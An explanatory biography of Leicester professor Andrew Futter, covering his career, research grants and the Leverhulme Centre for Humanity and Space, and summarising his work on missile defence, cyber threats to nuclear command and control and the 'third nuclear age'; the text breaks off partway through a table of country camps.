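# Andrew Futter's career and work on nuclear politics

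## Education, academic posts and research grants

Andrew Futter is Professor of International Politics at the University of Leicester, in England. He studies nuclear weapons, mainly how changes in non-nuclear technology affect nuclear deterrence. He began with missile defence, moved on to cyberattack (interference with computers, software or data), and from 2020 led a European project that covered both, along with several other technologies. Since 2026 he has also run a research centre on humanity and outer space, a subject that overlaps with nuclear strategy.

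### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the attacker believes the victim could still retaliate after being hit first. Strategists therefore care less about how many weapons a country owns than about how many would survive. A country that can absorb an enemy's first attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a secure second strike. A counterforce strike, which targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threatens that ability.

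In an example with invented numbers, state B has 100 nuclear missiles. If state A attacks first and destroys 80 of them, B can still fire 20 at A's cities. A's leaders know this, so they leave B alone. A then builds a ballistic missile defence, a system that detects and intercepts ballistic missiles in flight, and it can stop 15 missiles. The system makes little difference against B's whole force, because 85 missiles still get through, but it matters a great deal against the 20 that survive a first strike, because only five get through.

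A has added no nuclear weapons and may sincerely regard its shield as defensive, but it would now lose less by striking first. Perhaps five missiles would still be enough to deter it. That depends on what A's leaders are willing to lose, which can't be calculated, and B's planners can hardly rely on it. They may build more missiles, or they may prepare to fire at the first warning of an attack, before A can destroy anything, which creates the risk of firing on a false alarm. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons, and A's shield has weakened it in both respects.

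B's surviving missiles are also useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and gives launch orders. If A could compromise B's command and control with a cyberattack, it might prevent the launch of the 20 surviving missiles and not need to intercept any. Even the suspicion that A can do this may make B's leaders fire sooner in a crisis.

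### Birmingham, Warwick and Leicester

In his University of Birmingham doctoral thesis, *The evolution of the US ballistic missile defence debate 1989-2010* (2011), Futter asked how missile defence went from one of the most divisive issues in American security policy to something the country largely took for granted. He attributed the change mainly to domestic politics, specifically the balance of institutions and party pressures under each president. Technology and the international system had a secondary role, slowly altering the setting of the debate. In his later projects, he gives technology a central place and studies how weapons affect everyone's nuclear calculations rather than why a government adopts them.

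David Dunn and Adam Quinn supervised Futter's thesis. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's main public funder of social science, supported it. In 2010, before he finished the thesis, he spent time in Washington on a visiting fellowship with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The fullest dated record of his subsequent career is his own, on Towards a Third Nuclear Age, the website of the European project. He was a visiting lecturer at Birmingham and a teaching fellow at the University of Warwick before joining Leicester as a lecturer in January 2012. He became associate professor in 2014 and professor in 2020. He held two more fellowships, at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, from September to December 2015, and at the Nobel Institute in Oslo in spring 2017. From September 2017 to January 2020 he was director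 of research for politics and international relations at Leicester.

Other biographies differ slightly from this account. The author's note in Futter's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2016 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, lists him as a senior lecturer, two years after he says he became an associate professor. The University of Birmingham's notice for a talk he gave there, *Nuclear strategy in the cyber age*, also lists his old student as a senior lecturer. British universities often use "senior lecturer" and "associate professor" for the same grade, so the two titles probably refer to the same rank.

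Of the three fellowships, Futter held only the Washington one before he joined Leicester. A reader could easily think he held all three before then, because his University of Leicester staff profile, *Professor Andrew Futter*, and RUSI's *Professor Andrew Futter* both list them without dates, as posts he held "previously".

Futter gave his inaugural lecture, the public talk that usually follows promotion to professor, in the university's centenary series. In a July notice, Towards a Third Nuclear Age (2021) summarised the lecture's argument that the risk of nuclear use was higher than it had been for at least a generation, and that the causes were political and normative as well as technological.

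### The first two grants

The ESRC also funded Futter's first large project after his doctorate, awarding him £167,000 over three years for a study titled "Cyber Warfare and Nuclear Strategy: Changing the Utility of Nuclear Weapons in Global Security". The University of Leicester's announcement, *Research grant for study into nuclear weapons and cyber warfare*, dates the award to "early July" but omits the year. It was almost certainly 2013, because the university's later submission to the national assessment of university research, *Securing nuclear weapons systems against cyber threats*, dates the research from October 2013 to August 2016, and the announcement describes Futter as a lecturer, a post he held until 2014.

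The grant came from the council's Future Research Leaders scheme. Futter set out to learn whether the spread of new cyber capabilities to more states and other groups was eroding the ability to use nuclear weapons and governments' confidence in them. He planned to interview officials, practitioners and academics, in both computing and politics, in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. He also planned to hold an international conference at Leicester in the second year and publish a book in the third, with policy briefings for the British and American governments and for NATO. The book, *Hacking the Bomb*, came out in 2018, about two years after the funded research ended.

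Soon afterwards, Futter won a much larger award, a European Research Council Consolidator Grant, which is for researchers several years past the doctorate. He applied in the 2019 call, according to *Non-nuclear weapons and the revolution in nuclear order*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's register of the research it funds. The grant was worth €1,642,826 and ran from August 2020 to July 2025, according to Towards Third Nuclear Age's *About* page. It let him build a team to study how non-nuclear weapons that can threaten nuclear forces might change the global nuclear order.

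That term has ended, so two of the biographies are out of date. Leicester's staff profile still describes Futter as "currently leading" the European project, and RUSI's lists him as its current principal investigator. Neither mentions what is now his main administrative post.

### The Leverhulme Centre for Humanity and Space

That post is the directorship of the Leverhulme Centre for Humanity and Space, which has £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Space Park Leicester's *University of Leicester receives record £10m funding* describes the award as the university's largest ever for research in the social sciences, arts and humanities, and puts the number of new research posts at 42. The Trust had spent £100 million on ten such centres over the previous decade, and in its centenary year it put £30 million into three more, including Leicester's.

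The centre has £1 million a year, compared with about £56,000 a year from the ESRC award and about €330,000 a year from the European one. The two earlier grants paid for research that Futter had designed around his own question, while the centre's funding pays for an institution where most people work on things far from nuclear weapons.

The idea for the centre came out of Humanising Space, an initiative that Henrietta O'Connor, a professor at the University of Leicester, and her colleagues set up before Futter joined. Leicester already did a great deal of space research, nearly all of it in engineering and the physical sciences, and some staff thought the humanities and social sciences should have a part too. The university's *£1 million funding to support new doctoral research into arts and humanities* dates the working group to September 2022. Futter said in an interview for the university's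 *Understanding what it means to be human in the new space age* (2026) that he joined "a couple of years later" and that his role was to build on what was already there. That would mean he arrived around 2024, not long before the award.

The public record is less clear about why the university chose a nuclear scholar as director. Futter's entry on the University of Leicester's *Our people* page gives his subject as the politics and strategy of nuclear weapons. It lists his qualifications for the directorship as experience of running large projects and of working with partners outside universities. The deputy director, Rossana Deplano, is the specialist in space law. She also directs a £1 million award from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, separate from the Leverhulme grant, which will pay for nine doctoral students over six years in collaboration with the centre.

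The centre divides its work into four themes:

- Peace, security and governance, including what rules could keep space peaceful.
- Development, sustainability and fairness, including who benefits from space activity.
- Living and working in space, and what a growing reliance on space means for life and work on Earth.
- Communication, representation and experience, which covers how people record and imagine space, in science fiction among other places.

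Futter insists on the "and" in Centre for Humanity and Space. He told the university's interviewer that people sometimes call it the Centre for Humanity *in* Space, which wrongly suggests that it studies only astronauts and settlements. The same mistake appears in his own quotation in the funding announcement. The centre's research is broad. At a symposium in spring 2026, which Space Park Leicester's *Space Park Perspectives* (2026) reports, one researcher spoke on how eleventh-century monks at Malmesbury Abbey understood comets. Another compared the experiences of long-term astronauts with those of long COVID patients, to see what researchers might learn about monitoring health in space from the patients' accounts of fatigue.

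Dates for the centre's beginning vary, partly because the university has used the word "launch" for two different events. Leicester won the funding in early 2025, the date the Leverhulme Trust (2024) gives in its accounts, and the centre opened about a year later. In an advertisement for a centre manager, the University of Leicester (2025) expected an official launch in February 2026 and offered a contract from the first of that month. The university's *Projects* page also gives February 2026 as the start, and the manager and an administrator joined then. Seven postdoctoral researchers had arrived by the spring symposium.

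In late August 2026 the university expected to hold the centre's ceremonial launch in September. The spring programme had placed the event at the National Space Centre in Leicester. At the end of November the University of Leicester's *Inaugural lecture to explore space exploration's overlooked impact on Earth* (2026) announced the centre's first annual lecture, by the historian Asif Siddiqi, on how space exploration has affected communities and environments in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

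In his own research at the centre, Futter returns to nuclear weapons. At the spring symposium he outlined a plan to study the role of "nuclear" in space politics as a policy concept and norm, a military capability, a source of power for engines, and a lingering risk from past tests and possible accidents. He was already supervising related work, and three of the seven doctoral projects on his staff profile concern space, including one on American nuclear power for space propulsion.

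The closest link to Futter's earlier work is a doctoral project he offers with Wyn Bowen of King's College London, described in the University of Leicester's *Nuclear strategy, security and space*. Ballistic missiles pass through space, and satellites give the first warning of a launch. Satellites also carry military communications and guide precision weapons, which makes them tempting targets in a war. Students can examine how interference with early-warning satellites affects deterrence, and whether missile defences in orbit would undermine mutual vulnerability, in which each side remains open to the other's retaliation. The project's examples include President Donald Trump's proposed "Golden Dome" missile shield and the fear that Russia might place a nuclear device in orbit. If state A blinds the satellites in state B's command and control system, B may not know that an attack is coming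 until the missiles land, and its leaders would have to decide whether a sudden loss of signal was a fault or the start of a war.

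## Research on missile defence and cyberattacks

Futter's first book, *Ballistic Missile Defence and US National Security Policy* (2013), is a history of the US missile defence policy that President Trump's Golden Dome continues. He then studied cyberattacks, which, like missile interceptors, can threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

### How missile defence became normal

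The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty kept American and Soviet missile defences small from 1972 to 2002. It let each side defend two sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology*, Futter (2021) explains that the limits were meant to restrain the arms race by preserving mutual vulnerability. The United States opened one site in 1975 to protect a missile field and closed it shortly afterwards. The Soviet system around Moscow was still running in 2021.

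Futter's history of American missile defence begins in 1989, when Ronald Reagan left office. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, had divided American politics so sharply that each side saw any gain for the other as a loss for itself. By 2012 there was a fair degree of consensus in favour of a limited system.

Futter covers each president in turn. George H. W. Bush was a "pragmatist" on missile defence, the Star Wars era ended in Bill Clinton's first term, and Republicans pressed for deployment in Clinton's second. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty and began deploying interceptors. Futter calls Barack Obama "the reluctant convert", and Obama is probably the best evidence for the book's claim that missile defence became normal, since he continued the policy despite having little enthusiasm for it. He replaced Bush's plan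 for long-range interceptors in Eastern Europe with another system, which by 2021 consisted of a radar in Turkey, land-based interceptors in Romania and Poland, and ships in the Mediterranean.

The publisher's summary of the book attributes the change to better technology and a growing perception of missile threats, whereas Futter's doctoral thesis put domestic politics first. The two accounts are compatible if technology and perceived threats slowly widened what was politically possible while parties and presidents determined the timing. The timing favours the thesis, because deployment followed a change of party in the White House after years of Republican pressure.

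Only some missile defences unsettle a rival. A battlefield system such as the American Patriot protects a small area against shorter-range missiles, so an enemy can still retaliate against distant cities. A national system covers a whole country, so it could blunt retaliation from an enemy already weakened by a first strike. The American Aegis system is harder to classify because some of its interceptors might be able to help with national defence.

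Futter accepts that Russia and China could overwhelm the American interceptors deployed so far. He thinks Russia will still object, because its planners worry about how the system may develop and suspect that launchers in Europe could be converted to fire offensive missiles. Analysts generally see Russia's hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, as partly a response to missile defence.

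In 2013 Futter and Benjamin Zala, another scholar of international politics, applied this reasoning to Obama's plan for nuclear disarmament. The United States expected to rely more on missile defences and precise conventional weapons as it cut its nuclear arsenal. Futter and Zala argued that this obstructed the plan, because rivals that could not match these weapons had more reason to keep their nuclear arsenals. The argument about incentives is good, but it doesn't establish that Russia or China would have disarmed if the United States had limited these weapons, and both have other reasons to keep their nuclear weapons.

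Routledge, which published the missile defence book, quotes one reader who found that Futter "succeeds in making sense of the miasma of names, dates and technologies". Publishers select favourable comments, so the quote is little help in finding the book's weaknesses. His other early book, *The Politics of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), is an introductory textbook that had reached a second edition by 2021.

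### What a cyberattack could do to a nuclear system

According to Dunn's *New Statesman* article *Can nuclear weapons be hacked?* (2018), Futter interviewed people in Britain's Ministry of Defence and Royal Navy, former American officials, and experts from Russia, China, India and Pakistan for *Hacking the Bomb* (2018). Much of the book's argument had already appeared in his 2016 RUSI paper, whose introduction had the same title as the book.

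Futter starts from what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they give the order and never go off otherwise. An extra lock makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it may also delay an authorised one. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that either failure damages deterrence, because a threat isn't credible if the weapons may not fire, and the enemy gains little by behaving well if they may fire anyway.

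Nuclear command and control has gone wrong many times without a cyberattack. In 1979 a technician at NORAD, the North American air defence command, loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and missile crews across the United States went on alert. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD twice produced false warnings. In 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with 50 long-range missiles after a circuit card came loose. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's rule that someone could often cause on purpose what can happen by accident. This is not always possible, because an accident does not prove that an outsider could reach the fault behind it.

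Futter separates "enabling" attacks, which are meant to cause a launch or explosion, from "disabling" attacks, which are meant to prevent one. He counts false warnings as enabling, although they differ from the rest because the attacker deceives a government into launching its own weapons instead of tampering with the weapons directly.

| Part of the system | What an attacker might do | Likeliest attacker | Possible result |
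|---|---|---|---|
| Secret designs and operating plans | Steal them | States | A rival copies the weapon, learns to counter it or prepares to sabotage it |
| Warning sensors and their data | Fake an attack | Terrorists or other third parties | Leaders "retaliate" against an attack that never happened |
| Warning and communications links | Blind or jam them | States | Leaders miss a real attack, or their launch order never arrives |
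| Weapons and their components | Plant faults during manufacture or repair | States | The weapon fails when its owner needs it |
| Launch controls | Send a false order | Terrorists or other third parties | An unauthorised launch |

Theft is by far the most common of these. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator, discovered a German hacker searching American military computers for material on nuclear weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative. The hacker turned out to be working for the KGB. Spying can also be preparation for sabotage, and the victim usually can't tell which is happening because the intrusions look much the same.

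Futter's main example of an attack on warning systems comes from Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian nuclear site. Israel reportedly took control of Syria's air defence radars so that their operators did not see the aircraft coming. How it did so remains unclear. The radars belonged to a conventional network, so the raid is only an analogy for an attack on nuclear early-warning systems.

A state that fears disabling cyberattacks will make its nuclear weapons easier to launch, which helps anyone trying to cause an unauthorised launch or provoke a mistaken one. This makes it difficult to defend against both kinds of attack at once. Futter thinks the United States and Russia have mostly chosen to guard against disabling attacks, and he regards missiles that can fire within minutes as the greatest danger. He also worries about India and Pakistan, whose decision times are so short that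 even a simple attack to overload a network could cause escalation. China is thought to run some conventional and nuclear forces through shared systems, so an American attack on its conventional forces could look like an attack on its nuclear forces.

Futter thinks a directly hacked launch is the least likely outcome, and in 2016 he called talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" probably over-hyped. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years and considerable expertise to perfect, killed nobody and may have delayed Iran only temporarily. He also thinks nuclear retaliation is currently a poor response to cyberattacks because it would be disproportionate, which makes the threat hard to believe, though he doesn't rule it out in an extreme case.

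### The trouble with the word "cyber"

Some people use "cyber" only for attacks over the internet, others include information warfare, and others mean the whole digital age. Futter complains that analysts therefore disagree about the size of the threat when they are discussing different threats. In 2016 he chose the broadest meaning, which included faulty software and human operators as well as hackers. He later argued in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that scholars should stop using the word, and in his 2021 paper he used "computer network operations" instead.

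The new term is clearer but, by Futter's own earlier definitions, narrower. It covers attacks on computer networks and spying through them, but not obviously accidents like a loose circuit card or a training tape in the wrong machine. His argument depends heavily on such accidents.

### Air gaps and the dispute over Trident

An air-gapped system has no physical connection to unsecured networks. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was air-gapped, but Stuxnet still infected it, probably through a USB drive that an unwitting worker carried inside. Futter makes the broader point that an air gap does not protect a system while people are writing its software, making its parts or updating it. Malware planted at any of those stages could lie dormant for years.

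In his slides on the book, Futter adds that some countries use foreign hardware and software in their most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons. He doesn't name the countries, and the RUSI paper cites confidential interviews for a similar concern, so readers can't check the claim.

Old equipment may be safer from cyberattack. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2013 that parts of the American system were hard-wired from point to point, which made outside attack very difficult. A former official told Futter that Britain's firing chain was protected "precisely because it is so outdated". Futter therefore calls modernisation a double-edged sword and advises governments to keep nuclear systems "simple, separate and secure".

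Britain relies on submarines armed with American-built Trident missiles, and its government has been reluctant to discuss their exposure to cyberattack. Parallel Parliament's *Cyberattack* (2015) reproduces a House of Lords exchange in which Lord West, a former head of the navy, asked whether the whole firing chain was still air-gapped, as it had been until 2006. The minister, Lord Bridges, promised to write to him and said publicly only that the government safeguarded the deterrent against cyber threats. Defence Online (2017) reported that in May 2017, days after a cyberattack had crippled parts of the National Health Service, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, said the submarines "are safe and operate in isolation when they are out on patrol". The ministry has repeatedly made the same claim, according to the South China Morning Post.

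Futter had published his reply a year earlier, during the debate over replacing the submarines. In *Is Trident safe from cyber attack?* (2016), written for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he argued that a force so dependent on computers and complex software must be assumed vulnerable in some way. His main worry, quoted in The Herald, was malware introduced during construction or while a submarine was in port for maintenance. Submarines on patrol also receive radio messages, including weather data for targeting. He later told Dunn that Britain doesn't write the missiles' code, and he doubted anyone in the country could check it thoroughly. An attacker might also target the reactor or the navigation system instead of the missiles.

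The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a disarmament think tank, agreed with Futter in 2017 and called the claims that nobody could penetrate the isolated systems "false". But Fallon and Futter were partly answering different questions. Fallon was talking about whether an outsider could break into a submarine on patrol, and Futter about whether something harmful might already be aboard, so Fallon could be right without refuting Futter. Neither man showed publicly whether a usable weakness exists. Futter didn't think the risk was enough reason to scrap Trident, and Dunn reported that it ranked low among concerns in the field.

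### Attacking missiles before launch

A government can also use cyberattacks for missile defence. Stopping a missile before launch is known as "left of launch", and in 2016 American officials were considering cyberattacks for this purpose. In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) sets out their reasons before arguing against them. One was that the United States could never afford enough interceptors for every missile that might threaten it. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that disabling some missiles early would reduce the burden on the interceptors. Admiral Archer Macy, a former head of the Pentagon's missile defence organisation, put it more bluntly: "We cannot simply play catch." A supporter could add that malware might stop a launch without anyone bombing the site.

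Futter's first objection is that using cyberattacks for missile defence turns a policy of protection into one of pre-emption. An interceptor is used only after a missile has been launched, but a cyberattack probably requires the attacker to enter the enemy's networks well beforehand and act before any launch.

He also argues that rivals can count interceptors but not cyber capabilities. In the earlier example, state B can answer state A's interceptors by building more missiles. If A has malware instead, it might disable none of B's missiles or all of them, and more missiles of the same type won't help if they share the same flaw. A can't easily reassure B either, because revealing the malware would show B what to fix. Futter, borrowing a phrase from the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig, warns of "mutually unassured destruction", in which states no longer trust their own ability to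 retaliate.

Other countries may copy the practice too, and the United States depends on computers as much as any of them. Futter would prefer a moratorium on cyberattacks against nuclear command and control.

The disagreement is largely about whom the policy is aimed at. American officials had limited threats in mind, such as a missile from a smaller hostile state, and against such a state their case is fairly strong. Futter accepts that this was the aim but doubts that Moscow or Beijing would believe it, because the United States has had little success persuading them that its interceptors are not directed at them. His advice may have come too late. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a belief that the United States carried out left-of-launch cyberattacks on North Korea in 2017, and that these may have caused failed launches. Missiles under development often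 fail anyway, so the failures alone are weak evidence of cyberattacks.

### Reviews and later evidence

Bandyopadhyay (2021), reviewing *Hacking the Bomb* for the *International Journal of Nuclear Security*, admired the book's range and plain language but objected that Futter often could not verify his arguments, because nuclear systems and cyber capabilities are both classified, and that he called for international norms without providing a blueprint for them. The second criticism is hard to answer, since a moratorium needs a way to check compliance and Futter himself says that nobody can count cyber capabilities. Futter acknowledges this problem and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about terrorist threats. Lawrence Freedman, the historian of nuclear strategy, was more favourable in *Foreign Affairs*, calling the book "valuable" and stressing its advice to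 keep control systems simple and separate from other networks.

The secrecy affects some of Futter's claims more than others. The NORAD false alarms and the infection at Natanz are documented. His claim that hackers could get into a particular country's nuclear command and control is an inference from those events, general facts about software, and interviews that readers cannot check. His view of how leaders would react is a further inference, because nobody has seen a nuclear crisis in which one side knew its weapons had been hacked.

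The University of Leicester has described Futter's research as the first major academic work on the new cyber risks to nuclear weapons. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since his RUSI paper cites a 2009 study of hacking nuclear command and control and builds on a list from Stephen Cimbala's 2012 book on nuclear weapons in the information age.

His expectation that nuclear forces would become more digital has held up well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, found in 2020 that almost nine in ten planned modernisation programmes included new digital components, according to War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*. US Strategic Command was working to harden its nuclear communications against cyber threats, so the military evidently took the danger seriously. It is much harder to say whether these changes have made nuclear use more likely, because better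 protection may have offset some of the new weaknesses. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, from the London think tank Chatham House, identifies many of the same problems as Futter, including human error and insecure supply chains. But its researchers were also outsiders, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than an inspection of the real systems would be.

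## The third nuclear age project

Futter's books on missile defence and cyberattack each examined one way of weakening a country's ability to retaliate. In *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, Futter and Zala (2021) asked what would happen once a state had several such means at once. They expected a third nuclear age, in which non-nuclear weapons shape nuclear politics as much as nuclear weapons do. The European project had begun six months earlier with much the same idea.

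Strategic non-nuclear weapons are non-nuclear systems that can threaten or blunt an enemy's nuclear forces. They include missile defences, precise conventional missiles, new ways of hunting submarines, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks. The European project's title uses the term "strategic conventional weapons" for the same systems. The phrase "third nuclear age" was in use before Futter and Zala adopted it, and they cite two earlier articles with it in their titles, by Smetana in 2018 and Naylor in 2019.

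### How one nuclear age led to the next

In Futter and Zala's account, the first nuclear age ran from 1945 to the end of the Cold War. The main fear was that a war between the superpowers would end in a nuclear exchange, and both sides kept enlarging their arsenals. They managed the danger through arms control and mutually assured destruction, in which each could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

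The second age began between 1989 and 1991, when attention moved to the spread of nuclear weapons to regional powers, "rogue" states and terrorists. Many American strategists doubted that threats of retaliation would work on such enemies. They preferred deterrence by denial, which means persuading an enemy that its attack would fail because American forces would destroy its missiles on the ground or in flight.

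Futter and Zala trace today's weapons to that preference. As early as 1993, the American strategist Brad Roberts recommended missile defence, stealthy long-range attack, anti-submarine weapons and precise conventional firepower. In 2002 the Bush administration's review of nuclear policy combined nuclear and conventional, offensive and defensive weapons in a "new triad". Supporters said the non-nuclear weapons were for use only against rogue states, but in principle they could threaten any country's nuclear forces. Russia and China never fully accepted that a second nuclear age had begun, but they still had to reckon with the weapons that came out of it, and they started building their own.

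Then rivalry between the great powers returned. Futter and Zala describe the result, "somewhat simplistically" in their words, as "First Nuclear Age politics with Second Nuclear Age technology".

Futter and Zala also argue that people bring nuclear ages about by choice, writing that "Nuclear ages begin in the mind." An age becomes real once a view of the main threat is conventional wisdom and governments buy weapons and leave treaties because of it. Different decisions could therefore prevent a third age, which they called "entirely avoidable". This argument fits the United States well, since its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty followed years of argument that Cold War rules no longer applied. Russia and China had less freedom to choose, since on Futter and Zala's own account they were largely reacting, while Washington chose these weapons.

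### A first strike without nuclear weapons

The attack Futter and Zala envisage has three steps. Sensors find the enemy's nuclear forces, including mobile missiles and perhaps submarines. Conventional missiles and cyberattacks then destroy or disable most of those forces. Missile defences intercept whatever the victim still manages to fire.

The result of the earlier invented example is the same if state A's strike is non-nuclear. The strike disables 80 of state B's 100 missiles, state A's defences stop 15 more, and five get through. Futter and Zala conclude that a limit on missile defences means little unless it also takes account of the owner's offensive weapons.

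The result also depends heavily on how many missiles B starts with. If A disables the same share of a force of 20, only four survive and the defence can stop them all. If B has 1,000 missiles, 200 survive and 185 get through. This fits Futter and Zala's expectation that countries with small arsenals will feel the effects first.

Futter and Zala say that such a strike is not yet feasible and may never be. They think an attack out of the blue will remain unlikely, because A would be risking its cities on largely unproven weapons. But governments have to decide now what forces they will have in ten or twenty years. Futter and Zala quote Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, who recalled building forces to balance Soviet ones that "might exist tomorrow". B's planners may do the same, which could draw A into an arms race over an attack it can't carry out.

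The fear would matter most once a war had started. A's leaders might be tempted to disable B's missiles before B could use them, which they could do without breaking the taboo against using nuclear weapons. B's leaders, expecting this, might fire first. They might also mistake a smaller attack for one on their nuclear forces, because a missile that can hit an airfield can often hit a nuclear base too.

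The step most open to doubt is finding B's missiles. Better sensors help the attacker, but B can move its missiles more often, deploy decoys or jam the sensors. If B hides its missiles well enough that the strike disables only 60, then 25 get through instead of five. Futter and Zala discuss countermeasures only briefly. They answer doubts about the technology by arguing that fear of what a rival may develop matters at least as much as what works today.

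That answer is reasonable because worst-case planning is common, but it means that almost no failure of the weapons in practice would count against the thesis. B's planners also know about decoys and jamming. If hiding missiles is cheap, they have less reason to build more or to keep their existing ones ready to fire.

### Four possible futures

Futter and Zala think the most likely outcome is an arms race in which nuclear-armed states respond to non-nuclear weapons by improving and enlarging their nuclear arsenals. These states would keep a secure second-strike capability, but it would be fragile and take many more weapons to maintain. Futter and Zala compare this with the 1950s and 1960s, but with more countries involved. They also suggest that fewer new countries might seek nuclear weapons, because a small new arsenal would be an easy target. This is doubtful, because North Korea built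 its arsenal despite facing far stronger conventional forces, and a government that fears attack may want even a vulnerable arsenal.

In another future, one state gains a lead that undermines its rivals' second-strike capability, at least temporarily. In 2021 the United States was the obvious candidate. The leading state might take more risks, partly because it believed that others saw its intentions as defensive. Its rivals would keep their missiles on high alert and rush countermeasures into service before testing them properly. Futter and Zala consider this future highly destabilising.

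They would most like to see restraint, in which governments limit these weapons through arms control or agree on norms for using them, but they doubt it would be permanent. Cold War arms control usually came after the weapons, and they think restraint may again have to wait until after a period of racing. They thought it conceivable that the United States would freeze its programmes to avoid an expensive race, but they saw no sign of the political will to do so. President Trump's Golden Dome plan has since taken American policy in the opposite direction.

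Restraint would also require Washington to accept mutual vulnerability again, which some strategists think would be a mistake. Ichimasa's *The Future of the "Second Nuclear Age"*, in a volume from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, summarised an argument that mutual vulnerability can embolden a revisionist state with weaker conventional forces, because it knows that its stronger rival can't escape retaliation. An American ally near such a state may think that the stability Futter and Zala want to restore would make it easier for that state to apply pressure below the nuclear level.

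They consider the last of the four futures the least likely and most transformative. In it, non-nuclear weapons spread so far that no country can count on its nuclear forces, and governments come to rely on non-nuclear ones for deterrence instead. This might conceivably lead to nuclear disarmament.

### Whether these weapons could help disarmament

The political scientist Tom Sauer has argued that strategic non-nuclear weapons might help disarmament. This is compatible with Futter and Zala's 2013 argument that American conventional superiority gave weaker rivals a reason to keep their nuclear weapons, because that argument was about one country being far ahead. In the disarmament version of Futter and Zala's fourth future, the main powers are roughly level in non-nuclear weapons, so nobody needs nuclear weapons to make up for being behind. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether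 the powers could ever reach that balance.

Futter and Zala are pessimistic about the technological route to disarmament. Rivals would have to test and deploy their weapons more or less in step, and no non-nuclear weapon is likely to be as destructive as a nuclear one. A country losing a conventional war might still use any nuclear weapons it had left. Conventional wars might also become more frequent. In a separate book chapter, Futter and Zala set out three pathways and thought only one of them might lead towards a non-nuclear world. They acknowledge that the restraint they prefer would keep nuclear weapons at the centre of world politics and probably close off the technological route, though the moral, legal and political routes would remain open.

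Futter returned to the subject in *Deterrence, disruptive technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age* (2022), a paper for the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. He wrote that new technology and competition among several nuclear powers were arriving together in a "perfect storm". He asked whether managed deterrence could keep providing the peace that many people believe it provided in the past, leaving open whether it did.

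### From weapons to world politics

The European project began with the question of how strategic non-nuclear weapons would change the global nuclear order. The team planned to use interviews, archives, a war game and workshops in the regions it studied, according to CORDIS's *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, a progress report on work up to March 2023. The team chose four regions: the Euro-Atlantic, South Asia, Northeast Asia and the Middle East. It spent the first 18 months mainly recruiting researchers and mapping the weapons.

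During those months the team decided that it also had to study geopolitics and norms, the shared ideas about what states should do with nuclear technology. It later brought in more of the Global South, and nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons. The team told the European Commission that these changes were "unforeseen at the start", but they came early. Five months into the project, Futter (2021) was already listing political and normative causes alongside technological ones in *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, an essay for Russia's Valdai Discussion Club. The team explains in *The Project*, a page on its Third Nuclear Age website, that new weapons require a rethink of the nuclear order but arrive within wider political structures.

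In *The return of nuclear great power politics*, Futter and Zala (2024) argued that almost 30 years of apparent American dominance had distorted Western thinking. Scholars and officials had concentrated on rogue states and nuclear terrorism, and "nuclear security" had displaced the older worry about nuclear war. Futter and Zala looked at three changes: the return of nuclear threats in the Euro-Atlantic, the nuclear balance in the Western Pacific, and the rise of a non-aligned nuclear great power in the Global South, presumably India. They recommended learning from both the Cold War and the older balance of power among several states. Lessons from the older system are harder to apply because its states had no nuclear weapons.

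As part of its work on norms, the team held a workshop in Jakarta in March 2024. Futter and the Indonesian diplomat Felicia Yuwono describe it in *The Third Nuclear Age in Southeast Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Most governments in the region reject nuclear deterrence. Of the ten countries in its nuclear-weapon-free zone, only Singapore had not signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Several of these governments want nuclear power stations, and many people there feel that Western worries about proliferation have unfairly kept the technology from them.

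Futter and Yuwono found no evidence that fear of a clash between the great powers was directly driving military modernisation in Southeast Asia. Smuggling and nuclear terrorism, the typical concerns of the second nuclear age, were still central to security planning. Where the idea of a third age appealed to people at all, the appeal was "overwhelmingly" about energy and development. These findings are good evidence for the team's claim that nuclear politics looks very different from different places, but they are also a problem for the claim that everyone is entering the same new age.

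### The four camps

The team turned its regional work into a book, which is free to read online. *The Global Third Nuclear Age* (Futter, Castelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 countries and draws on sources in several languages. The book also uses dozens of interviews with current and former officials, experts and academics, according to the team's *New Book published from Third Nuclear Age team* (2025). Each chapter discusses one country under the same three headings of technology, geopolitics and norms. The team sorts the countries into four camps and expects friction between the camps to define the third nuclear age.

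| Camp | Countries |
|---|---|
| Activists and protestors | Austria, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, South Africa |
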